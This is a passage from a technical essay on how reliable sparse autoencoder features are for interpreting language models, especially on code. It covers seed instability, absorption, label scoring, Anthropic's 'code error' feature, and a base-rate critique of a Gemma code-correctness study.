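The unstable features did not reappear individually across runs, but together they occupied a similar region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The 80 features matched almost perfectly across SAEs with different seeds, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it differently. They do not claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

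### Larger dictionaries and divisible features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries of different sizes converge on the same list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). They trained eight GPT-2 SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

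Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it gets worse, the combined SAE is counting the same content twice, and the new feature should replace the similar old ones. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's features by their cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above it tended to harm it.

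Each increase in dictionary size that was tested added both new features and features that overlapped with existing ones, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some of the overlap came from feature splitting. In an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues, for example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

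Other features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features of the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an example of three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty favors the nine even though they add no information. In code, this might produce separate features for "loop in Python" and "loop in Java", where a programmer would expect one feature for loops and one for each language.

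To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs whose inputs are the feature directions of another SAE. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts were often similar to features of smaller SAEs. This is good evidence that the original features were not atomic, but it doesn't show that the parts are, because researchers also train the meta-SAE to be sparse and choose its size. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

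### Absorption

Feature splitting is mostly harmless if a researcher can find all the resulting features. Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature stays in the dictionary but fails to activate on some cases it should cover.

Suppose a model represents "this is an assignment" along (1, 0) and "this is `+=`" along (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 0) on a plain `=` and (1, 1) on `+=`, which is also an assignment. A dictionary with those two directions as features would be easy to understand, but both features would have to be active at strength 1 on `+=`, giving an L1 penalty of 2.

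If the second direction is changed to (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can rebuild `+=` at strength 1.41, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active features from two to one. The encoder can achieve this by scoring the first feature with (1, −1), which gives 1 on `=` and 0 on `+=`, and the second with (0, 1.41), which gives 0 on `=` and 1.41 on `+=`. Both dictionaries give exact reconstructions (apart from rounding), so training favors the second dictionary because its penalty is lower.

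The "assignment" feature in that dictionary would look convincing, because it would be active only on assignments. But it would be inactive on `total += x`, so a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't treat this line as an assignment, even though the activation contains the assignment direction at full strength. Switching the feature off would also have no effect on how the model processes `+=`.

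Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple setting where one property never occurs without another, and observed it in small SAEs trained on artificial data. They then looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. One Gemma Scope feature seemed to track words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead.

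The feature for "short" pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general feature did. But it was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, which the SAE represented in the feature for "short" instead of the general feature.

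Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one specific feature has by far the largest effect. Absorption could be measured only up to layer 17, because in later layers the model has already moved the information about the letter to another token.

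Absorption rates measured on a spelling task can't be assumed to hold for code, but programming has many of the hierarchies that cause absorption. For example, every `for` loop is a loop, and every `IndexError` is an error.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Absorption can occur even when each concept has its own direction. Other concepts don't fit a single direction, such as the weekdays, which some models arrange in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds (curved shapes with few dimensions, such as circles or bent sheets) for ages, temperatures, days and colors in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

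An SAE could represent a circle with a small group of features that together span its plane. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and, for each concept, added features one at a time to see how many were needed to reconstruct its shape. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Many features covered overlapping parts of the same shape, which the researchers call dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that were active on years with the same last digit and others for the decade.

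This may also explain part of the disagreement between seeds. One SAE might cover a circle with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can produce any point on the circle as a weighted sum of the two nearest directions. But each direction in one dictionary is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, which is a cosine of 0.5, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would match none of them.

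Some programming concepts could have this form, such as how deeply a line is nested or how many items a list holds. A search for one "nesting depth" feature might then find only features for particular depths. Bhalla and colleagues suggest grouping features by how they occur together. In their comparison, this recovered known shapes better than grouping them by similar direction. They consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the groups less clear.

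### Random models and random dictionaries

If a result reflects what a model has learned, it should not appear in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described a sample of features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in new text.

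In the larger models, the descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random starting vector. A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and the later layers apparently preserve enough of it for an SAE to find. That is enough to produce a feature that activates on `def` or `+=`, and a description such as "the keyword `def`" would get an excellent score.

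However, features in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models stayed tied to one token or a few. The share of stable features also fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a random GPT-2, although many descriptions still scored well. A code feature is therefore more likely to reflect something the model learned if it covers different ways of writing the same thing and reappears with another seed.

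Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, and in some they fixed the encoder rows or decoder directions at random values. In a milder version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

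The milder version nearly matched ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a labelled concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a city without changing others. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. But the constraint still left these SAEs plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can have a component of length 0.6 in a direction that training chooses. With the decoder completely frozen, the explained variance dropped to 58%, and the score for editing facts dropped to about 0.6.

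The single-feature test matters most for studies of code, and one of its tasks was to identify programming languages. In one comparison, SAEs with completely frozen decoders were as accurate as ordinary ones (0.70 for both). Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Anyone who picks the best of 73,728 features for "buffer" should run the same search in a randomised SAE and report both scores.

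### Limits on recovery

Artificial data allows a direct test of whether SAEs recover the true features, because those features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-entry vectors, each mixing about 20 of 3,200 features, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found only 3 features but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three types of SAE found 7–9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which suggests that SAEs could miss features for unusual security flaws. Unlike real features, the features in this data occurred independently of one another.

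Mathematical results give little assurance that a dictionary's features belong to the model. Finding the best sparse dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and there may be more than one. The known guarantees require strong conditions. Bhalla and colleagues proved that a dictionary can capture a curved shape in *k* dimensions with exactly *k* features if the reconstruction error is small, some *k* features span the right space, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2*k* − 1) or more. For a circle, with *k* = 2, the cosine limit is one third. Split features often point in similar directions, so they can easily exceed this limit. The proof also assumes an ideal search for the feature strengths, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in a single pass.

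A larger dictionary may not help as much as one would hope. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated training as a decision about how many SAE features to spend on each property of the data. If every property needs just one, a larger dictionary adds the next most common properties in order. But a common curved property can keep absorbing features, because each additional one lowers the loss slightly. They assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common property is proportional to *i*^−(1+α) and that *n* features reduce the loss on a property in proportion to *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of properties that *N* features discover grows only as

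*N*^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many properties. In one simulation, 100 million features covered just 3 million properties. It is unknown whether real SAEs behave this way. In experiments with shapes whose points also varied in distance from the center, the benefit of extra features soon levelled off.

Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey also concludes that an SAE finds the true underlying structure only under certain conditions. They call this "recoverability", and it is a stricter requirement than a classifier being able to read a concept from the activations. They say recovery can fail because the concept has the wrong shape for the dictionary, the sparsity rule allots too few or too many features, the training text lacks examples, or the encoder computes feature strengths badly. In one artificial experiment they cite,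 a method recovered all the features when its assumptions about feature frequencies were right and 3.9% when they were wrong. Failing to find a feature doesn't show which of these problems is the cause. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want studies to report recovery separately from reconstruction error, and to treat neither as evidence that a feature is interpretable, useful or part of the model's own computation.

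### Useful without being unique

Most of these critics still think SAEs are worth using. Paulo and Belrose call the features "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the usual evaluations rather than SAEs themselves.

A feature can be useful even if its dictionary is not the only correct one. Training with another seed might not have produced the feature, but it is still useful if it reliably identifies insecure code in programs that nobody used to select it, or if it changes the generated code in a predictable way.

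But accepting the reply means giving up a literal reading of "the model's concepts". The list of features depends on the seed, the dictionary size, the sparsity rule and the training text as well as the model, so the number of features is not a count of the model's concepts.

A feature that reappears in SAEs trained with different seeds is less likely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still be a distortion that lowers the training loss every time. For example, an "assignment" feature that doesn't fire on `+=` gives the SAE a lower loss than the feature a programmer would want, so it could well appear in run after run. A researcher who finds a "loop counter" feature in one SAE should therefore look for it in others, and also test it on loop counters that aren't among the feature's top examples.

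## Evidence from the text that activates a feature

An SAE's features have no names, so researchers usually start by reading the text on which a feature is active. They run a corpus (a large collection of text) through the language model and the SAE, record the feature's strength on every token, and collect the passages where it is strongest. A person or another language model then reads these passages and writes a short label, such as "loop counters in Python".

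### From passages to a label

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, list reading top examples as one of the main ways people analyse SAE features. They labelled 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, by showing GPT-5 mini the 16 passages where each feature was strongest. One label describes declarations and type names in C, C++ and graphics code, which a programmer can understand immediately. Another covers `yml`, `compile`, abbreviations such as "MX", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". This second label may describe its examples accurately, but it doesn't name a concept. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out such labels with a language model, which is told to give a low score when a label lists different meanings, even if every example matches one of them.

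Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for labelling whole dictionaries of features. They ran 10 million tokens of mostly web text through the model, picked 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, marked the active tokens and their activation strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200, and the labels scored about as well as human-written ones.

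A passage of 32 tokens contains perhaps three or four lines of code, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer passages. In code, those could include features for whether a variable holds the best value so far, or whether a function checks its input before using it. The choice of corpus also affects how many features can be labelled. In one Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131K features, 15% of the features were not active on any of the 10 million tokens, so there were no examples to base their labels on. With text closer to the SAE's training data, this fell to 1%.

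### Scoring a label

Researchers test a label by giving it to a second language model and asking it to predict the feature's behaviour on text that the first model didn't see. There are three common versions of this test:

- In simulation, the second model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- In detection, it predicts which whole passages activate the feature.
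- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on `return` only in functions that call themselves, and its label is "the keyword `return`". The label does well at fuzzing because the marked tokens are `return`. Detection can expose the mistake, but only if the test includes ordinary functions, which the label wrongly predicts will activate the feature. If the inactive passages are random web pages, hardly any contain `return`, and the wrong label passes both tests. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*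 (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore uses inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. These were better at exposing wrong labels, which tended to be too broad.

The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features of Pythia 160M and of Apertus 8B, a newer open model, while changing one choice at a time: the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the label, or the label's wording. One of the four corpora was code from GitHub. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance, and the same was true for simulation scores. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

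Averages hide this problem, since Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. Some differences between corpora are legitimate, because a feature for Python syntax should behave differently on GitHub and on Wikipedia. But the best-scoring features also changed between two corpora of general web text, where that explanation doesn't apply. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier study, was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

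A single score for a code feature is weak evidence unless someone repeats the test with other examples. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose the examples, how many times they sampled them, which model wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability. Even a stable score would not show that the SAE had learned the right directions, because the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored almost as well as ordinary ones.

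### The tokens a feature promotes

Top examples show which inputs activate a feature, but researchers can also look at which outputs it makes more likely. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector stored for that token. Replacing the final vector with the feature's direction shows which tokens the feature promotes and which it suppresses. This calculation requires no text, but it ignores how later layers use the feature, so it is more reliable for features near the end of the network. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) develops a broader account of features from the model's weights.

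A feature of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, shows why the second view helps. The ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of one word, including "Code", "codes", "CODE" and "coded". But GPT-3.5 Turbo's automatic label is "programming code keywords and related terms", which suggests that the feature is active on `def` and `return`, and GPT-4o mini's is "references to coding and programming within text", which suggests that it is active in articles about software.

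This SAE takes its activations from before GPT-2's first layer, where a token's vector contains only the token and its position. The feature therefore cannot distinguish computer code from a dress code or a postal code, and there is no reason to expect it to pick out Python files. "The word *code*" would be a better label than either of the automatic ones.

Other features are easier to understand from their outputs than from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes words about reputation more likely, although the passages that activate it have no simple property in common. A code feature that promotes `return` might similarly be active after loops, assignments and comments. A label based on those passages would be vaguer than one based on the promoted token. Still, a list of promoted tokens is only a prediction of what the feature does during generation,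 which researchers can check by changing the feature's activation.

### How Anthropic arrived at "code error"

The best-known label for a code feature comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for features active on code, because one can say precisely whether a program is correct. They examined the examples that activated each feature most strongly, and also wrote their own inputs to test possible labels.

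The feature, 1M/1013764, belongs to an SAE with about a million features. It caught their attention in a Python session containing this function:

```python
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

The feature was active on the misspelled variable. This activation fits several labels, including typos in Python, typos in any programming language, typos in general, and errors in code. Templeton and colleagues tested more inputs to decide between these labels.

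| Input | Feature active? | Label it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | Yes | Typos in Python |
| "turn rihgt" in English directions | No | Typos in general |
| `1 / 0` | Yes | Typos in code |
| `repeat("hello", -1)`, where the number is how often to print the message | Yes | Typos in code |

They also looked through passages from the SAE's dataset that activated the feature. These included array overflows, a claim that 1 equals 2, attempts to add a string to an integer, writes to a null pointer, and programs that exit with an error code. They concluded that the feature represents many kinds of errors in code.

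In a footnote, they say they have not established that the feature covers all errors, and they suspect many other features represent particular kinds of error. "Code error" could therefore correctly describe the text that activates the feature and still be a poor guide to which bugs will activate it. The feature was also the only concrete example they had found of an abstract code feature that spans many languages. Some of their features for Python syntax were also active on Java, but not on more distant languages such as Haskell.

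Each test was designed to rule out a specific alternative, which makes this much better evidence than a list of top examples. But the English directions differ from the Python function in almost every way, not just in whether the typo breaks something. A closer comparison would be this function:

```python
def add(left, rihgt):
    return left + rihgt
```

The variable is still misspelled, but the function works. If the feature were active here, the label "odd names in code" would fit the misspelling examples as well as "code error" does.

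Another possible label is "an error message is likely to follow". Most of the examples fit it, since a bug in an interactive session usually leads to an error message. The call with −1 is a partial exception because it is legal in Python and prints nothing, although the model may still have predicted an error message. Templeton and colleagues also changed the model's output by forcing the feature on and off. The examples of active text alone don't show which label is right, how often the feature is active on correct code, or how often it is inactive on a bug.

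### A feature for functions that add

Templeton and colleagues' second example is better controlled. Feature 1M/697189 is active on the names of functions that add numbers, and at the end of the definitions of such functions. It is active on `bar` if `bar` returns `x + y`, but not if it returns `x * y`. That alone could mean that the feature only tracks a nearby plus sign, so they also tested a function that does its work by calling another one:

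```python
def foo(x, y):
    return x + y

def goo(x, y):
    return x * y

def bar(x, y):
    return foo(x, y)

tmp = bar(1, 2)
```

The feature is also active on `bar` here, but not when the body of `bar` calls `goo` instead. The two programs differ in one name, and each contains one plus sign and one multiplication sign, so neither the name `bar` nor the presence of a plus sign can explain the difference. To distinguish the two cases, the model has to connect `bar` with the function it calls, and that function with its operator.

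This is good evidence that a single feature can track what a piece of code does. But the tests cover only a few short programs that the researchers chose, so they don't show how well the feature would work on a real codebase. The feature may also be tracking the plus sign through the chain of calls, rather than addition itself. Testing a function that returns `sum([x, y])` would help separate these explanations, because the function adds without using the sign.

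### Weaker activations

Labels based on top examples often fit only the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues chose four features that were easy to interpret and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each feature's label fit about 1,000 of its activations, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (clearly identifies the text). The labels fit the strongest activations very well but fit weaker ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

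They suggest that the model may use a feature's strength to express confidence, that a feature may be weakly active on related ideas, that the SAE may have separated the features badly, or that the label may be slightly wrong. They are not very concerned about the weakest activations, because the strongest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for explaining what the model does, but someone who wants to use a "buffer overflow" feature to find bugs must choose a cut-off, and the top examples don't show what kind of code activates the feature just above that cut-off.

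Choosing examples from the whole range of activation strengths only partly solves this problem. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels written from top examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed many weaker activations. Labels written from the full range covered more cases, but some were too broad to be useful. Researchers who also test their labels only on top examples would not notice this difference.

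### Texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature

Even if every activation fits the label, the feature may be inactive on much of the text that the label describes. The label may be broader than what the feature tracks. Reading the text that activates a feature measures only specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present, because it is difficult to collect texts about a concept without bias.

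Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by leaving out the label. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it.

Researchers tested a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well on new passages written by GPT-4.1 mini. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written bad passages, the researchers asked people to compare 62 of the passages that failed to activate a feature with the original passages that had activated it. People rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals,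 compared with 83% for other passages that did activate the feature.

Only about 6% of the well-labelled features had this problem, but the sample was favorable. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and features that often became inactive when the passages were shortened. These two filters removed almost 80% of the sampled features. A feature for a rare security flaw would probably have failed the first filter, and one that depends on a whole function might have failed the second. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, as absorption would predict. So an inactive "SQL injection" feature would not show that a file is safe.

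### Concepts and surface cues

A label can also name a concept when the feature only tracks words or symbols that often appear with that concept. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a blog post about GPT-2, describes a feature that seemed to specialise in Python but was active mainly on `):`, closing parentheses and keywords such as `for` and `if`. This is weak evidence, since the experiment used only 70 short texts and the LessWrong forum automatically rejected the post for relying on AI writing.

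Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested the problem much more thoroughly, though on written reasoning instead of code. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text. Inserting a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. In the combination with the lowest share, the effect was large for 23 of the 45 affected features and small for 16.

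Many of the other features depended on more than a few words, so Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what activated each one and to write counterexamples. It wrote ordinary text in the style of reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay", and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a reasoning feature.

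Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations on reasoning contain a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", at strength 5. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text. It has the same total size, but is spread over 25 perpendicular directions at strength 1 each (√25 = 5). As in the earlier shrinkage example, an L1 penalty with weight λ lowers each strength by λ/2, but not below zero. With λ = 2, the cue falls to 4 and the other 25 strengths fall to zero. The SAE retains only the cue, even though its dictionary contains all the right directions. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for the L1 penalty and a similar result for TopK, but their model is idealised and leaves out how SAEs are trained.

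Ma and colleagues set a strict test by giving Gemini up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. A search that long might find some for almost any label, including useful ones. Running the same search on features with well-established labels would show how far the failures are specific to reasoning. Ma and colleagues also say that the model may represent reasoning across many features, or in a form that no single feature captures.

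Feature labels may be less error-prone for code than for prose in some ways, because a symbol such as `+` is part of what the program does and not just a sign of the writer's style. But a feature labelled "buffer overflow" could easily track `strcpy`, a C function that often causes overflows. It would then be active on every safe use of `strcpy` and miss overflows caused by a badly written loop. The top examples could still fit the label perfectly, because so many passages containing `strcpy` would also contain the flaw.

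Text that activates a feature can establish an association between the feature and a concept within the text that researchers sampled or wrote. This association is enough to justify a hypothesis, such as that the feature represents code errors. To test whether the feature responds specifically to errors, researchers need programs already labelled as correct or faulty.

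## Evidence from comparing labelled code

To find features that represent errors, researchers collect two sets of programs, such as ones that pass their tests and ones that fail. They run both sets through the language model and the SAE, then rank the features by how much their activations differ between the sets. This contrastive method starts from a concept instead of a feature, so researchers can use it to search the SAE's whole dictionary, including features that nobody has labelled yet.

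Comparisons of labelled code are hard to interpret, mainly because two sets of programs nearly always differ in more than their labels. Programs that fail their tests tend to be attempts at harder problems, and repaired functions are often longer than faulty ones because the repair adds a check. A feature that separates the sets may respond to any of these differences.

### Four ways to rank features

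Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used two scores. The separation score compares how often a feature is active:

separation = (share of faulty programs that activate it) − (share of correct programs that activate it)

The t-statistic compares how strongly it is active:

*t* = (μ_F − μ_C) / √(σ_F²/*N*_F + σ_C²/*N*_C)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength on faulty (F) and correct (C) programs, and *N* is the number of programs in each set. Tahimic and Cheng compute μ and σ only from programs on which the feature is active, but their formula divides by *N*, which also counts programs on which it is inactive. As printed, the formula therefore overstates the evidence for features that are rarely active.

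Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, had each faulty function together with its repaired version. They ranked features by the mean absolute difference, which is the average change in a feature's strength between the two versions, ignoring whether it went up or down:

Δ = (|*z*(faulty₁) − *z*(repaired₁)| + … + |*z*(faulty_*N*) − *z*(repaired_*N*)|) / *N*

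A fourth option is the AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the probability that a feature is stronger on a randomly chosen faulty program than on a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the feature doesn't separate the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Ranking features by AUROC gives the same order as ranking by the Mann-Whitney U statistic, a standard way to compare two groups by rank.

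These scores can disagree completely. Take 100 pairs of programs and three invented features:

- The "switch" is active on 60 faulty programs and 20 repaired ones, with an average strength of 1 in both sets.
- The "dial" is active on every program, but it is always 0.5 stronger on the faulty version. Its strengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each set.
- The "wobble" has strength 10 on one version and 20 on the other. The faulty version gets the 20 in half of the pairs and the 10 in the other half.

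| Feature | Separation | *t* (active programs only) | Mean absolute difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Dial | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Wobble | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |

The separation score fails to identify the dial feature, and this version of the t-statistic fails to identify the switch feature. The mean absolute difference favours features that are strong and sensitive to edits of any kind, so it ranks the wobble feature far above the others, even though that feature cannot distinguish faulty code from repaired code. AUROC gives the most sensible ranking here, but it can still rank a feature for long functions above one for errors if the faulty functions happen to be long.

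The t-statistic also grows with the number of programs, so a large value may reflect a small difference measured across many programs. Because some features in a large dictionary will separate the sets by chance, researchers have to choose the feature using one group of programs and test it on another.

### Measuring a detector

To use a feature as an error detector, researchers choose a cut-off and flag every program on which the feature is stronger than that. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are faulty. Recall is the share of faulty programs that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

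F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 doesn't count the correct programs that a detector leaves unflagged, so a detector that flags every program can have a high F1. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share *p* of programs that are faulty, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.67 when half the programs are faulty and 0.82 when 70% are.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem by using all four possible outcomes:

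MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The detector flags TP faulty programs and FP correct ones, and leaves FN faulty programs and TN correct ones unflagged. MCC is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for guessing. By convention, it is also 0 for a detector that always gives the same answer.

### Predicting whether Gemma's code will work

Tahimic and Cheng looked for correctness features in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs. They gave the model the problems in MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of about 1,000 short programming tasks. Each prompt contained a description of the task, three test cases and the comment "# Solution:". They always took the model's most likely next token, so each prompt produced one fixed program. They labelled a program correct if it passed all three tests and incorrect otherwise.

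They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing. Every prompt ends with the same comment, so any difference in activations between two prompts must come from the text before it. To remove features for common language patterns, they excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of a sample of general text. They used half the problems to choose features, 10% to set cut-offs and steering strengths, and 40% for testing.

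After searching all 26 layers, they kept the top feature for each outcome under each score:

| Feature | Layer | Score | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14439 | 16 | *t* = 5.086 | Predict correct code |
| 5441 | 19 | *t* = 5.680 | Predict incorrect code |
| 11225 | 16 | Separation = 0.221 | Steer towards correct code |
| 2853 | 25 | Separation = 0.201 | Steer towards incorrect code |

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng wanted features that are active almost only on one kind of program, since these should be safer to add. The best feature they found for correct code had a separation score of only 0.22 out of a possible 1, meaning it was active on 22 percentage points more of the correct cases than of the incorrect ones.

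The error-predicting feature had a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821 on the test problems. The feature for correct code had a precision of 0.362, a recall of 0.828 and an F1 of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng concluded that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. They suggested using the error-predicting feature to flag programs for developers to review.

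### What the base rate explains

Gemma solved 29.9% of the MBPP problems, so 70.1% of its programs were incorrect. Labelling every program "incorrect" would give an F1 of 2 × 0.701/1.701 = 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's 0.821.

The same features gave similar results on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which solved 38.4% of the problems. Because the model failed on most problems, always answering "incorrect" would give an F1 of 0.762. The error-predicting feature scored only slightly higher, at 0.772, but Tahimic and Cheng took this score as a sign that error detection survives instruction tuning.

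The paper doesn't report the pass rate of the test problems separately, and a different rate would change the comparison. If 67% of the programs had been incorrect, always answering "incorrect" would score 0.80. Other percentages in the paper suggest the actual numbers. In the later experiments, the shares of correct programs that stopped working (14.66%, 18.97% and 83.62%) match 17, 22 and 97 out of 116. The 4.04% of incorrect programs that steering fixed matches 11 out of 272. The 116 correct and 272 incorrect programs add up to 388 problems, about 40% of MBPP, with a pass rate of 116/388 = 29.9%.

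If the prediction test used these same 388 problems, the reported precision and recall imply the following counts:

| Rule | Incorrect programs identified (of 272) | Correct programs identified (of 116) | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-predicting feature | 268 | 3 | 0.821 for "incorrect" | 0.04 |
| Always "incorrect" | 272 | 0 | 0.824 for "incorrect" | 0 |
| Feature for correct code | 103 | 96 | 0.504 for "correct" | 0.20 |
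| Always "correct" | 0 | 116 | 0.460 for "correct" | 0 |

The alarm would therefore go off for 381 of the 388 programs, and four of the seven it didn't flag would be incorrect, so using it would save a developer almost no time.

The feature for correct code has the lower F1 but is the better detector. It beats its own baseline by 0.044, and 84% of the programs it doesn't mark as correct fail, compared with 70% overall. Because most programs are incorrect, a high F1 is easier to get for "incorrect" than for "correct". The results therefore don't support the claim that the model represents errors better than correctness.

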